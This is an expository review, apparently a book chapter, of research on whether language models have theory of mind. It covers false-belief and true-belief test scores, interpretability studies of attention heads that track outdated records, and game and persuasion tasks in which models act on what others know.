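de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. Because Ullman's stories were public and might have entered the training data, they wrote a new story for each of his principles. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box with toys inside and a Nike label. In another, a friend has told him to ignore the label.

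They gave full marks for a correct answer with a sound explanation and half marks for one that came close. The table shows their marks as percentages. Its first column covers ten questions on five kinds of change: a transparent box in a contents task, a label the character can't read, a friend's advice, a label the character wrote, and a phone call about a moved object. Its second column covers four questions about a moved object that remains in plain view.

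| Model | Five kinds of change | Moved object in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, not reasoning | 70% | 0% |

There are too few questions for the differences between the reasoning models to mean much. GPT-5 lost a full mark for saying which way Jake would turn his car at a road sign he cannot read, a question that has no clear answer. But the scores in the first column are far better than GPT-3.5's in early 2023, and they include the phone-call question, which people get right and GPT-4 had failed.

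In one task, Jake puts toys in a box, writes a label on it himself and then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys in and knew the label was wrong. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could solve the problem but did not reliably find the solution. The reversal is weaker evidence for this than the higher score with reasoning switched on, because a follow-up question can also push a model to abandon a correct answer.

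De Haan and colleagues extend this explanation to reasoning models in general. Earlier work on mathematics and similar problems had suggested that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions that the model it started from could already reach, without adding new kinds of reasoning, and they think the same holds here. On this view, GPT-3.5's failures in 2023 showed that odd wording could easily throw it off, and Ullman was wrong to infer that it lacked the ability. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, since they did not compare a reasoning model with the model it was trained from. They also treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, so their conclusion does not answer Block's argument that the process matters.

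All the models did badly on stories in which an object is moved but left in plain view. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude's summary of its reasoning called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room, and that a model relying on words has to work out its effect laboriously.

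The human results make this hard to accept. People can picture a kitchen, yet in the experiment by Strachan and colleagues they tended to say that Lucy would look where she had left the juice. The story about Adu has the same plot and the same misleading sentence, that he "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". Claude, GPT-5 and R1 got full marks on what Jake believed was in the see-through shoe box, and Grok-3-mini got half marks. The shoe-box story states that "you can see what is inside", whereas the stories about Adu leave the reader to infer this, so explicit wording may also matter. Either way, an error that people also make is poor evidence that a model has no theory of mind.

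The first reasoning models look less capable when tests include true-belief controls. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 using reworded ToMi stories, in which the character's belief is sometimes false and sometimes true.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
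| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

All of these are OpenAI models that the company has since replaced. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. With more effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, and its average did not change. Testing it only on false-belief stories would have made it look as if reasoning had given it a theory of mind.

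If o3-mini's wrong answers on the true-belief stories named the place where the object was first, the simple rule "name the first place" fits its answers better than the hypothesis that it correctly follows the character's belief. At high effort, the rule would predict 99.5% of its answers on false-belief stories and 71.5% on true-belief ones, or about 86% on average, compared with 64% for the belief hypothesis. By Dennett's standard, we should then prefer the rule, which doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs.

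One exception was o1, which improved on true beliefs with more effort. Four- and five-year-olds also make systematic errors on true-belief stories, so these errors may accompany a partial understanding of minds. But the results show that robustness to Ullman's changes and robustness to true-belief controls do not always occur together, and a model needs both before its answers are good evidence that it tracks beliefs.

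### Current scores

The older story tests no longer distinguish between the best models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions of 46 types, in Chinese and English. The Llama 2 models of 2023 scored 45% to 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On question types used in earlier tests, average scores clustered between 90% and 100%.

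The models were weak on questions about what another person can see or otherwise sense. Their median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This fits what Pi and colleagues found in GPT-4, and it lends some support to the idea that models have trouble imagining a scene. But Tong and colleagues told the models to answer with a single letter, so the scores don't measure how well they could do with time to reason. GPT-5.1 may also have had an advantage, because it helped write the questions and the researchers revised or discarded some on which it disagreed with human annotators.

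An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested whether knowing where an object really is distorts a model's prediction of where someone else will look. At every level of effort, GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container that fitted the character's belief. GPT-4o gave that container only 43% in one condition. In others it averaged about 77%, and some of its errors came from predicting that the character would go to where the right container had stood before it was moved. In tasks that didn't use stories, GPT-5 matched people in one of the two economic games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) and outperformed them in the other.

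*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the success of leading models on theory-of-mind tests as brittle under simple changes. Models look more brittle when scored more strictly. In the test by Nickel and colleagues, Llama 2 answered 74% of the questions correctly, but it answered all 16 questions about a story correctly for only 4.4% of the stories. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may be much more consistent, but scoring each answer separately can still overstate how reliably a model follows a character's belief.

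Developers have released stronger models since de Haan and colleagues ran their tests, and nobody appears to have published those models' results on the task where the moved object is in plain view. A fair version of the task would drop the sentence about what Adu doesn't know, say that he has looked around the room, and ask where he now thinks the flower is. It would also need human participants, because otherwise a model's wrong answer could again be the one most people give.

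## What models track when they answer correctly

Passing altered tasks and true-belief controls doesn't show how a model answers correctly. It may rely on remembered patterns from stories in its training text. It may have a mechanism specific to beliefs, as many researchers think people do. Or it may have a general mechanism that detects when a record, such as a memory, a photograph or a copied list, no longer matches the world. Experiments on the internal workings of mid-sized models favour the general mechanism, but they don't rule out a belief-specific one as well.

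### How far language statistics go

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured how much models pick up from text about what characters know. They tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. In a typical passage, John puts a book in a box and someone moves it to a basket, either in front of him or while he is away. The passage breaks off at "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". They also varied which place they mentioned first and which they mentioned last, so that a model could not do well by repeating either. Twelve scenarios, each in 16 versions, made 192 passages.

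For each passage they computed a single number:

log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

A model that takes John's knowledge into account should give higher log odds when he was away. Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) did so reliably. On average, the models gave the right place the higher probability 56.4% of the time, and the best model did so 74.5% of the time. Of the 613 people who each completed one passage, about 82.7% were right. Model accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

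Trott and colleagues then tested how well the models' log odds predicted which passages led people to choose the original place. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation. For every model, adding whether John had seen the move improved the prediction. What these models learned from text therefore does not fully account for how people respond, even though the models were trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

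Both people and models chose the original place more often when the last sentence used "John thinks" than when it used "John looks for", and the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. Kosinski had worried that the word "believes" might hint at a mistake. These results suggest that wording can give such hints and that a model can learn them from text alone.

The sample leaves out the strongest commercial models, which might predict people's answers better. But developers rarely disclose how they trained these models, so researchers would learn little from a better prediction about what a model can pick up from ordinary text. To find out how the 14 sensitive models arrived at their answers, researchers have to examine the models' internals, because probabilities alone don't show this.

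### Reading activations and changing them

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes the next word from the last token's activations after the final layer.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tried to read a character's belief out of these numbers in Mistral-7B, a small model that newer ones have long since overtaken. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor either sees or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from one head's activations whether the statement is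 true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x stands for the head's activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Some probes were trained to classify whether the statement was actually true, and others whether it was true according to Noor's beliefs.

Many heads encoded what was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying Noor's view, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. A probe could not reach this accuracy just by detecting whether Noor saw the swap, because the answer also depends on which milk the statement names. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that such representations are more reliable in larger models and in models further trained to follow instructions.

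A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, even though the hand doesn't use that information. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

When Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral's activations in the direction their probe associated with "true for Noor", its accuracy on false-belief questions barely changed, going from 33% to 30%. When they instead used a direction associated with "true for Noor but false in fact", that accuracy rose to 66%, although accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. The same direction also raised accuracy on questions about what a mistaken character would do next, from 30% to 40%.

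So a belief that a probe can read may have little effect on the answer. The direction that did affect the answer marks a mismatch between Noor's belief and the world. A general mechanism for outdated records would also have to mark this kind of mismatch.

### Looking back to who did what

Finding a useful direction doesn't explain how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. In one story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

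1. As the model processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for "second character" and "second container" together with the mark for "second drink". It does the same at "beer" with the marks for "first".
3. The question names Carla and the cup, so copies of their marks reach the last token. Attention heads match them with the marks stored at "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
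4. With this mark, the model goes back to the same place in the story and retrieves the word "coffee" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. Lookbacks work much like a library, where a reader gets a shelf number from the catalogue and then uses it to fetch the book.

The evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers copied the activations at the last token of a second story into the original one. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". When they copied the activations after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activations by then contained the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That answer is wrong in both stories, but we would expect it if the activations at that stage contained only "first drink", because the first drink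 in the original story is beer.

These steps have little to do with belief so far, since a model would also need them to answer who filled which container. Belief becomes relevant when the question is what *Bob* thinks is in the cup. If Bob cannot see Carla, the correct answer under the instructions is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe her actions, the model marks that sentence, and a further lookback retrieves information connected with Carla when the model processes the question. Swapping in activations from a story where Bob can see her changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee".

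This further lookback makes the model's answer depend on what Bob could have observed, a dependence that false-belief tasks are meant to test. But the story states outright who can see whom, and Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what information the lookback retrieves. They studied only questions the model answered correctly, and they warn against taking the mechanism as evidence of human-like intentions.

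### A switch between belief and reality

A model also has to separate what a character believes from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one part of the activations holds a colour without marking it as believed or real. Directions they trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality almost as strongly.

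Another part, which they call a router, sits at the end of the question and determines whether the model gives the real colour or the colour Anna believes the object to be. They took the router from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, and copied it into a question that the model normally answered with the real colour. The model then gave Anna's colour every time, and never the colour from the other text. When they removed the router for belief from OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, its accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing parts chosen at random had almost no effect.

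This mechanism may not be specific to belief. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports much the same format in smaller models for what a painting shows, what was true yesterday and what would be true if things were different. Directions that controlled one of these also controlled the others and belief. They scored between 0.71 and 0.89 in three model families, on a scale where 0 means no better than random directions and 1 means as good as directions trained for the kind of text being tested.

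The best evidence for a more specific mechanism comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on other models. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, though it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head in Pythia-1B, a very small model, cut its accuracy on questions about such false beliefs from 86% to 34%, while its accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the beliefs to 100%.

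The two sets of heads clearly do different things, but they might separate what the prompt contains from what the model already knew. The prompt states what James believes, so the model only has to repeat a city from the prompt to answer questions about his belief, whereas it has to recall the real venue from its training. If the same head also mattered for questions about a misprinted poster that gave the wrong city, it would not be specific to beliefs.

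### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues made this kind of comparison using three versions of the same problem. In each version, something records the state of the world before or after it changes. In the belief and photograph versions below, Bob moves a food truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. The third version is a short Python program.

| Version | Outdated record | Current record | Question |
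|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives away before Bob moves the truck | Alice watches Bob move it | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before the move | The photographer takes it after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes | What is that item in `b`? |

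In Python, `a.copy()` creates a separate list, which keeps the old item when `a` changes. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so the change appears under both names. The program has no characters with a point of view and no story to remember.

#### Swapping one head at a time

Sahin and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads, and repeated some of the analysis on Google's Gemma-2-27B. They used pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect. In one story, for example, the truck might move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has left. In the matching story, it would move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. When asked where Alice thinks the truck is, the model should answer Elm Avenue in both cases, but her belief is outdated only in the first.

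The researchers recorded one head's output at the end of the prompt with the outdated belief, and put it in place of the same head's output in the matching story. If the head carries only the answer, this should change nothing, since the answers are the same. If it carries the information that the belief is outdated, the model should shift towards Juniper Lane, where the truck started in the matching story. They scored each head by the size of this shift:

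score = (logit of predicted answer − logit of correct answer, with the swap) − (the same difference without the swap)

In other pairs, the answer changed while the belief stayed outdated or stayed current. In a third kind, both changed.

In Qwen, the heads that detect an outdated record were largely separate from the heads that retrieve the answer. The first group was concentrated in layers 29 to 35 and the second in layers 36 to 46. The sum of the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the result when both things changed. Gemma showed the same division and order.

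#### The same heads in all three versions

The researchers scored every head on each version of the task, so they could check whether the same heads matter in all three. For detecting an outdated record, the correlation between head scores was 0.90 for belief and Python, 0.85 for photograph and Python, and 0.76 for belief and photograph. Memorising Sally-Anne stories alone would not explain why a model uses the same heads for a Python list.

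It is odd that the belief tasks resemble the Python list tasks more than the photograph tasks. A correlation of 0.76 means that scores on one task account for only about 58% of the variation in scores on the other. The rest could reflect differences in wording or something that matters only for beliefs.

The correlations show that the same heads matter, but those heads could carry different information in each task. To test this, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 heads that detect outdated beliefs and calculated how their outputs differ between outdated and current records. They then shifted the outputs in that direction while the model worked on another version of the task. The table gives the effect on the answer as a percentage of the effect of the direction calculated from that version itself.

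| Direction taken from | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Python questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions from photographs changed the answers about Alice slightly more than directions from beliefs did. Applying the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect. Transfer was much weaker in other cases, particularly from Python to photographs, so calling this "the same mechanism" is a little too strong. The researchers also chose the 22 heads for their effect on belief stories, which may be why transfer to beliefs was strongest.

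The signal seems to work partly by changing which location the retrieval heads attend to. When the researchers removed it from stories in which Alice's belief was outdated, the heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding it to stories in which she had seen the move had the opposite effect. The answers changed less than the attention did. At the strength the researchers chose, adding the signal made Qwen answer with the old location in 31% of the true-belief stories, and removing it made Qwen answer with the new one in only 5% of the false-belief stories.

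#### What the signal might be instead

In these stories, the outdated answer was always the place mentioned first, so the heads could be applying a rule such as "name the first place". False-belief stories alone cannot rule this out. Sahin and colleagues checked it with Python programs in which the right answer was in the same position whether the record was outdated or current. Swapping the heads' outputs still had about 90% to 99% of its usual effect. This makes the simple rule unlikely, though the check covers only the programs.

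They also found that the signal is rather coarse. The heads distinguished a copied list from the original even when the question was about an item that had not changed, and there was no clear sign that they also registered whether the item asked about was out of date. If the same holds for people in stories, the signal would indicate that Alice has missed something but not what she is wrong about, which other heads would have to supply.

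Sahin and colleagues draw cautious conclusions from their results. They tested two models on three simple storylines, each with one change and two possible answers. They did not test whether the same heads matter in the complicated stories that ExploreToM generates, or when a character receives several pieces of news in turn. A very abstract template that covered photographs and programs as well as people could still explain the results. Finding a general mechanism also does not rule out belief-specific parts elsewhere in the model.

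### Photographs in children and in the brain

The photograph version comes from a 1990 study by the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik. Children watched a toy being photographed with an instant camera. Zaitchik moved the toy while the picture developed, then asked where the toy was in the picture. Three-year-olds tended to give the toy's new place, the same kind of mistake they make about Sally. That suggests they have trouble with outdated records in general. But in 1992 Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported that most autistic children in their study passed a photograph task and failed a false-belief task. We would not expect this difference if the two tasks needed only the same ability.

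Josef Perner, who had helped devise the original false-belief task, objected to the comparison. An old photograph correctly shows where the toy was when someone took the picture, so it is not false. Sally's belief is about where her marble is now, and it is wrong. A signpost that points the wrong way would be closer to a false belief. The same objection applies to the experiment on Qwen, where the photograph and the copied list are outdated but not false.

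Brain imaging also suggests a difference between beliefs and photographs. Sahin and colleagues describe studies in which the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Some researchers dispute that this makes it an area for thinking about minds. Its activity also reflects what a person in a story believes, whether or not the belief is true. By contrast, the heads that detect outdated records in Qwen carry little information about a record's content.

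In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the imaging method to 16 models. They ranked units by how much more strongly they responded to ten false-belief stories than to ten false-photograph stories, then switched off the top 1%. Scores on three false-belief tests fell no more than when they switched off random units. Switching off units found by comparing hard and easy sums lowered the false-belief scores more than switching off the supposed theory-of-mind units.

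This is weak evidence against a belief mechanism, because the method did no better at finding units for mathematics, which the models can certainly do. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) gives somewhat better evidence that theory-of-mind performance depends on mechanisms shared with other abilities. Disturbing a very small set of parameters changed models' theory-of-mind performance, but also affected their general language understanding and their ability to locate information in a text.

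### The chimpanzee problem

Researchers have long argued about whether chimpanzees read minds or only behaviour. In experiments that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. One piece of food lay in the open, and another lay behind a barrier where only the low-ranking animal could see it. The low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the hidden piece, which suggests that they knew what their rivals could see.

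The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and others replied that the animal might have learned only that dominant chimpanzees take food when nothing stands between it and their eyes. This objection is hard to answer because a chimpanzee that works out what its rival sees has to start from the same observable facts, such as the position of the barrier and the direction of the rival's head. A rule that predicts the rival's behaviour directly from those facts can therefore explain whatever a mind-reader does.

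Researchers can get around the problem by giving animals information about seeing that they could not get by watching others. In the 2019 study of great apes' anticipatory looking, apes first learned from their own experience whether a barrier was opaque or see-through, although the two kinds looked alike from a distance. They then watched an actor behind such a barrier. Only apes that remembered whether they had been able to see through it could work out whether the actor knew that an object had moved. The philosopher Marta Halina has argued that the objection is not specific to minds, because one can redescribe the evidence for any unobservable state without mentioning that state.

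A language model would be doing the equivalent of reading behaviour if it went straight from "Alice drove away before the move" to "Elm Avenue", with no state in between that represents what Alice believes. Andrew Whiten suggested that mind-reading involves such an intermediate state, which draws on many different cues and guides many different predictions, while a long list of separate rules would work without one. Researchers can look for this state much better in an open model than in an ape.

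Models show some evidence of such a state. Steele and colleagues compared stated beliefs ("Anna believes the cup is blue") with beliefs that the model had to infer from what a character saw. In Qwen, changing whose painting Carol had seen changed the answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Directions trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and directions trained on inferred beliefs controlled stated ones. Both kinds of evidence about a character thus lead to the same internal state. Zhu and colleagues found a direction using questions about belief, and it also affected the model's predictions of action. Two kinds of evidence and two uses are still few compared with the range people have, and these findings come from different models.

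### Is an outdated record a belief?

Suppose Qwen gets the food-truck story right by detecting that Alice's record of the truck is out of date. There are good reasons to deny that this is attributing a belief to her. The same heads do this for a Python list, and nobody would say that the model attributes beliefs to a list. A belief also combines with desires to produce action, unlike a record such as a photograph. Someone who knew only that records go out of date could tell where Alice last saw the truck, but not that she might want tacos, be surprised to find the street empty or change her mind after a phone call.

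The contrary view is that a belief about where a truck is may be little more than a record that guides where someone goes. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) quotes Dennett's remark that we might as well call a raccoon's inner state a belief as a "registration". He had said much the same of the chess computer's "belief-analogues". Using a general mechanism for outdated records need not count against the model either. People count money with the same arithmetic they use for apples, and they are still counting money. Similarly, the general mechanism could be part of attributing a belief whenever the record belongs to a person.

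The arithmetic comparison seems right, so the results from photographs and Python do not show that the model fails to attribute beliefs. But the signal alone is too little, because it does not contain whose record is outdated or what the record says. Some other part of the model has to connect it with Alice and with Elm Avenue. (Whether attributing a belief requires any particular inner state is a further question.)

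The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced could make that connection, since they keep Bob's drink apart from Carla's. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal determines whether the model needs the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then retrieves it. A model that did this would keep a separate record for each person, leave it unchanged when that person missed something, and use it to predict where they would go. That would come much closer to attributing beliefs than detecting outdated photographs does. A direct test would need a story in which Alice and Bob hold different false beliefs about the same truck, so that detecting an outdated record would not be enough to tell their beliefs apart.

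## Whether models act on the beliefs they attribute

A model could keep a separate record of what Alice believes and use it only to answer questions about her. Story tasks require no more than that, and the model never interacts with Alice. Dennett's condition concerns how a system treats those it interacts with. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards another person uses it to decide what to tell them, what to keep from them and when to ask them something.

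Researchers have begun to put models inside the situation, as players, persuaders or stage managers. Older models often described someone's beliefs correctly but did not act accordingly. Some models released since mid-2025 do act on what others know, and in a few tasks they do so as well as people. But a system could do well at most of these tasks by keeping track of who has seen what. OpenAI's o3 failed the one task that requires a player to find out what its partner knows and wants.

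### Predicting an opponent and playing against one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behavior. They argue that a language model that can predict an opponent may not use the prediction, although we assume that a person would.

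They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned one point, a tie nothing, and a loss cost a point. They measured adaptation by how far a model fell short of perfect play:

points lost per round = (points of the best possible player − points of the model) / number of rounds

A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, so it loses about one point per round by this measure. The last column of the table shows what each player would have lost if it had always chosen the move that beats the one it predicted.

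| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but still played almost at random. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap". The gap could also matter in conversation. Riemer and colleagues cite studies in which models did badly at adapting lessons to a learner's age or education, and at helping beginners to program.

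The failure may have little to do with understanding other minds, however. When Riemer and colleagues told the newer Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to play, it still lost 0.24 points per round, nearly three times as much as the table-based program. The model had nothing left to infer about its opponent, so its remaining errors must have come from choosing its reply. Riemer and colleagues attribute these errors to difficulty reasoning over a long record of play.

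By contrast, the distilled model, a small reasoning model, played slightly better than the table-based program but predicted only 64% of its opponent's moves. But it lost 0.91 points per round against an opponent that reacted to the model's previous moves.

The table-based program is the most relevant player for Dennett's purposes. It counts the opponent's past moves and learns which replies work best. It attributes no mental states to anyone, yet it played far better than the ordinary language models. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they want to measure a capability, and they think it makes no practical difference whether an agent has a model of anyone's mind. By their standard, Dennett's behaviourist could have full functional theory of mind. The game can show that a model fails to use its predictions, but no score in it could show that the model is a second-order system.

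### Whether a model's answers fit together

If a model predicts actions using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause them, it should be able to apply the same theory in a new setting and to infer beliefs from actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* describes tests of both. In the first setting, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the contents, what Jason believes they are, and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. The test covers all 243 combinations.

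If Jason is rational, he crosses the room only when he believes that the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's answers agreed better with a computational model that combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking than with versions that left one of these out. On this evidence alone, GPT-4o seemed to have a coherent theory of mind.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o an equivalent problem set at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every combination corresponds to one in the problem about Jason and the fruit. If GPT-4o had used one general theory, its two sets of predictions should have matched almost perfectly, but their correlation was only 0.48. When it inferred beliefs and desires from actions, the correlation between the two settings was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

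The last experiment compares answers within a single setting, so it avoids the objection that waiting 85 minutes is not the same as walking 50 steps, and that some people would rather sit through a romance they dislike. The researchers gave GPT-4o an action, asked what belief or desire explained it, and checked whether GPT-4o would predict the same action from that belief or desire. Someone who says that Jason walked to the basket because he thinks the box holds only oranges should expect a person with that belief to walk to the basket. GPT-4o fell short of this consistency even when the researchers accepted any explanation that led back to the action. They measured GPT-4o against perfect consistency rather than against people, who are not perfectly consistent either, and they tested only this model, in November 2024.

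Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, found a similar disconnection with much simpler material. Language models generated two-sentence stories, and human annotators checked them and kept 1,147. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models are asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. An updated version includes GPT-5.

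| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

GPT-5 almost always identified the character as unaware, yet in more than a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she knew. GPT-4o's written reasoning about one story shows how this can happen. Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would alert animal control, because its reasoning covered what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake.

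The scores on whether the action was reasonable are weaker evidence because the question is ambiguous. Buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea from the reader's point of view, and a model that judged it that way would score far below 50%, as several did. The question about behaviour is not ambiguous in this way. Three annotators had to agree that the right answer suited someone unaware of the problem. Gu and colleagues also report that people were more consistent than models across the three questions.

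The models did much better when the prompt included their own answer about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behaviour rose from 67% to 97%, and its score on judgement from 25% to 84%. GPT-4o reached 83% on behaviour but only 42% on judgement. So these models could usually work out what an unaware person would do, but without the reminder they often failed to consider that the person was unaware. A system that deals with people has to consider this without being reminded.

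### Bringing about a false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the Sally-Anne task round, so that the model has to give Sally her false belief. They adapted the ExploreToM generator to produce goals such as this: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in the reception. The model can move people and objects. One solution takes three steps:

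1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception.

Six models and 40 people attempted 600 such tasks, 440 of which involved a false belief. Each person did 15 tasks with a click-and-drag display, after passing two easy ones. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 79.5% of the time and people about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 47.5% of the time, which was not reliably different from the rate for people. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 36% and 34% of the time, and two older Claude models almost never did. Both people and models succeeded more often when the task was to bring about a true belief.

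People did about equally well in the hotel, hospital and wedding scenes, while GPT-5's results varied more. Slater and colleagues think this may mean that models rely more on associations between words. The human score is a modest standard because it comes from paid online participants using an unfamiliar display. People with a real stake in the result might do better.

The researchers also gave the models a question-and-answer version of every task. GPT-5 achieved the goal in 82% of the false-belief tasks where it had answered every question correctly, and in 73% of those where it had answered at least one wrong. Its answers about beliefs therefore only weakly predicted whether it could produce those beliefs. The two abilities also diverged in the distilled reasoning model, which did better on the tasks than on the questions.

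A system that knew only which actions produce which responses could probably have done as well as GPT-5. The characters go wherever the model sends them, see everything that happens in their room and learn nothing about other rooms, so "Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room" means little more than that she last saw it there. The three steps above work for any person and any object, and a program could follow them without considering anyone's mind. Tasks with two or three goals at once require more careful planning but are the same kind of planning problem.

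Olivia never acts on her belief, for example by going to the break room to fetch her laptop, so the game would go the same way if it weren't a belief. The researchers also tell the model which belief to produce, whereas Ashley's dog, if it really was deceiving him, had to come up with the idea that a false belief would get him out of the chair. Slater and colleagues say that their results don't show how the models succeeded and that the models may have used shortcuts.

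### Persuading a partner who volunteers nothing

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder task, a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose policy proposal A over proposals B and C. The persuader knows all nine facts about what the proposals would do, while the target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes. The target chooses C if it learns nothing more, B if it learns everything, and A only if the persuader reveals two particular facts and withholds two others.

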